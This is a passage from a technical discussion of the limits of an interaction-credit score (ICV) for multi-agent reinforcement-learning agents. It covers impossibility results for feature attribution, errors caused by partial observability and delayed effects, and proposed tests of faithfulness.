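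Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) make a more general argument in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, the best-known tool based on Shapley values, satisfies both conditions. If the class of possible models is rich enough, no test that uses such credits to infer how the output responds to small changes in a feature is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The proof keeps a model's behaviour fixed near the case in question and changes it elsewhere so that the credit takes any desired value.

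In experiments with neural networks on real data, SHAP did about as well as random guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input being explained sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images they were also no better than guessing.

The theorem does not cover the ICV, which is not complete because it violates efficiency, but the ICV has a similar limit. Suppose player 1 could have stepped aside instead of onto the key. One version of player 2 turns left only when the lock opens, and another turns left whenever player 1 moves. Player 1 gets a credit of +0.72 bits for stepping on the key with either version, but the key made a difference only to the first. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. If player 1 has five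 actions with fixed results, looking up player 2's policy after each of them shows whether the key made a difference in that state.

### Averages, hidden effects and delays

Because an ICV is an average over time steps, a move that helps the team finish early scores higher than the same move in a long game. Positive and negative effects can also cancel out, as they may have for the ball player in football. Reporting separate sums of positive and negative contributions alongside the average would reveal both problems.

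Partial observability causes other errors, because the ICV assumes that every agent observes the whole state. Selmonaj and colleagues say that the ICV also runs without modification when agents observe only part of the state, but may be less accurate, because a co-player's policy may not change in response to an effect the co-player cannot observe. If player 2 sees the lock in only half of all episodes, player 1's average credit for opening it falls to 0.36 bits, even though player 1 opens it just as often.

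The ICV does not assign the missing credit later, either. Suppose player 2 walks around a corner two steps afterwards and finds the lock open. Its policy changes during its own sub-step, and the ICV excludes an agent's effects on itself, so no agent gets credit. If player 3 instead pushes aside a box that was hiding the lock, player 3 gets credit for the whole change. When agents act on a history of observations, the observer must also decide whether to include a half-finished joint move in that history.

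A delayed effect can be missed even when everyone sees everything. Player 1 might step on a plate that opens a door three steps later. If player 2 has learned what the plate does, its policy may respond at once, and player 1 gets the credit. If it has not, the comparison ends before anything happens. An observer with a simulator could measure the effect $h$ steps later:

$$\Delta_h = \mathbb{E}\left[c^j(s_{t+h}) \mid \mathrm{do}(a^i)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[c^j(s_{t+h}) \mid \mathrm{do}(a_0)\right],$$

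where $c^j$ is player 2's certainty score and $a_0$ is a neutral action, such as waiting. This still uses no reward. It would also include the reactions of other agents in between, so it answers a different question from the ICV, and it requires more simulated runs as $h$ grows because chance has more time to separate the two futures.

### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what drives the behaviour it describes. To test whether the ICV is faithful, researchers could pick some moves with high credit and some with credit near zero, restore the state before each one, substitute a neutral action, and let the trained agents play on. If credit reflects how much a move helps the team, replacing the high-credit moves should reduce the team's reward more than replacing the others. The test only works in games with rewards, but a good result would give some reason to trust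 the scores in similar games without them.

Such a test takes many runs. If a team succeeds about half the time, 1,250 runs with the original action and 1,250 with the substitute give a standard error of 0.02 for the difference in success rates, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.1. The result also depends on which substitute is used. Waiting may be neutral on a grid, but a footballer who stands still can lose the ball, so in football it would be better to draw the substitute from the other actions that the agent's policy allows.

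Another approach is to use scripted agents whose effects are known in advance. One player could open the useful lock, another could open the lock to the pit, and a third could wander without affecting anyone. The wanderer should score zero, and any other result would point to an error in the intermediate states. The certainty score would probably rate the other two alike, which makes this a good test of the domain-knowledge advice. Observers would get the scores and a description of the game, but not the scripts, and would have to identify the player who opened the lock to the pit.

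Retraining would show whether a score is typical of a role or specific to one trained team. Researchers could train ten teams from different random seeds, keep the temperature and the entropy bonus the same, and compute the scores from the same initial positions. Because the numbering of agents is arbitrary, researchers would have to match agents across teams by what they do before comparing scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a reason to expect the scores to differ between teams. It proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once, because comparably good models can rank the same features differently.

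Teams may also divide the work differently, in which case an accurate ranking of the agents will differ from team to team. Such differences would not by themselves discredit the ICV. Repeating the replacement test within each team would show whether the agents' effects on success changed along with their scores.
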